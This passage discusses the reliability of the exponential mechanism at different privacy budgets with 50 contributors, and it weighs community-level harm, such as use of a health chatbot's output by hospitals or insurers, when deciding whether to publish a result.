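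With 50 contributors, the exponential mechanism is reliable at ε = 1 but not at ε = 0.1. The developer can publish noisy counts with their margin of error and should say how many questions share the same ε.

By this point the individual contributors are fairly safe, and harm to the whole community is the larger concern. Before publication, the developer should ask members, including some who disagree with the leaders, how a hospital or an insurer might use the result against them. The developer can forbid customers from using the model to make decisions about individual patients, but it can't stop a doctor from reading the chatbot's answer and making assumptions about the next patient. If members think that risk is worse than being left out, the developer should leave the result out, even though 50 contributors are willing and the model passes every privacy test.
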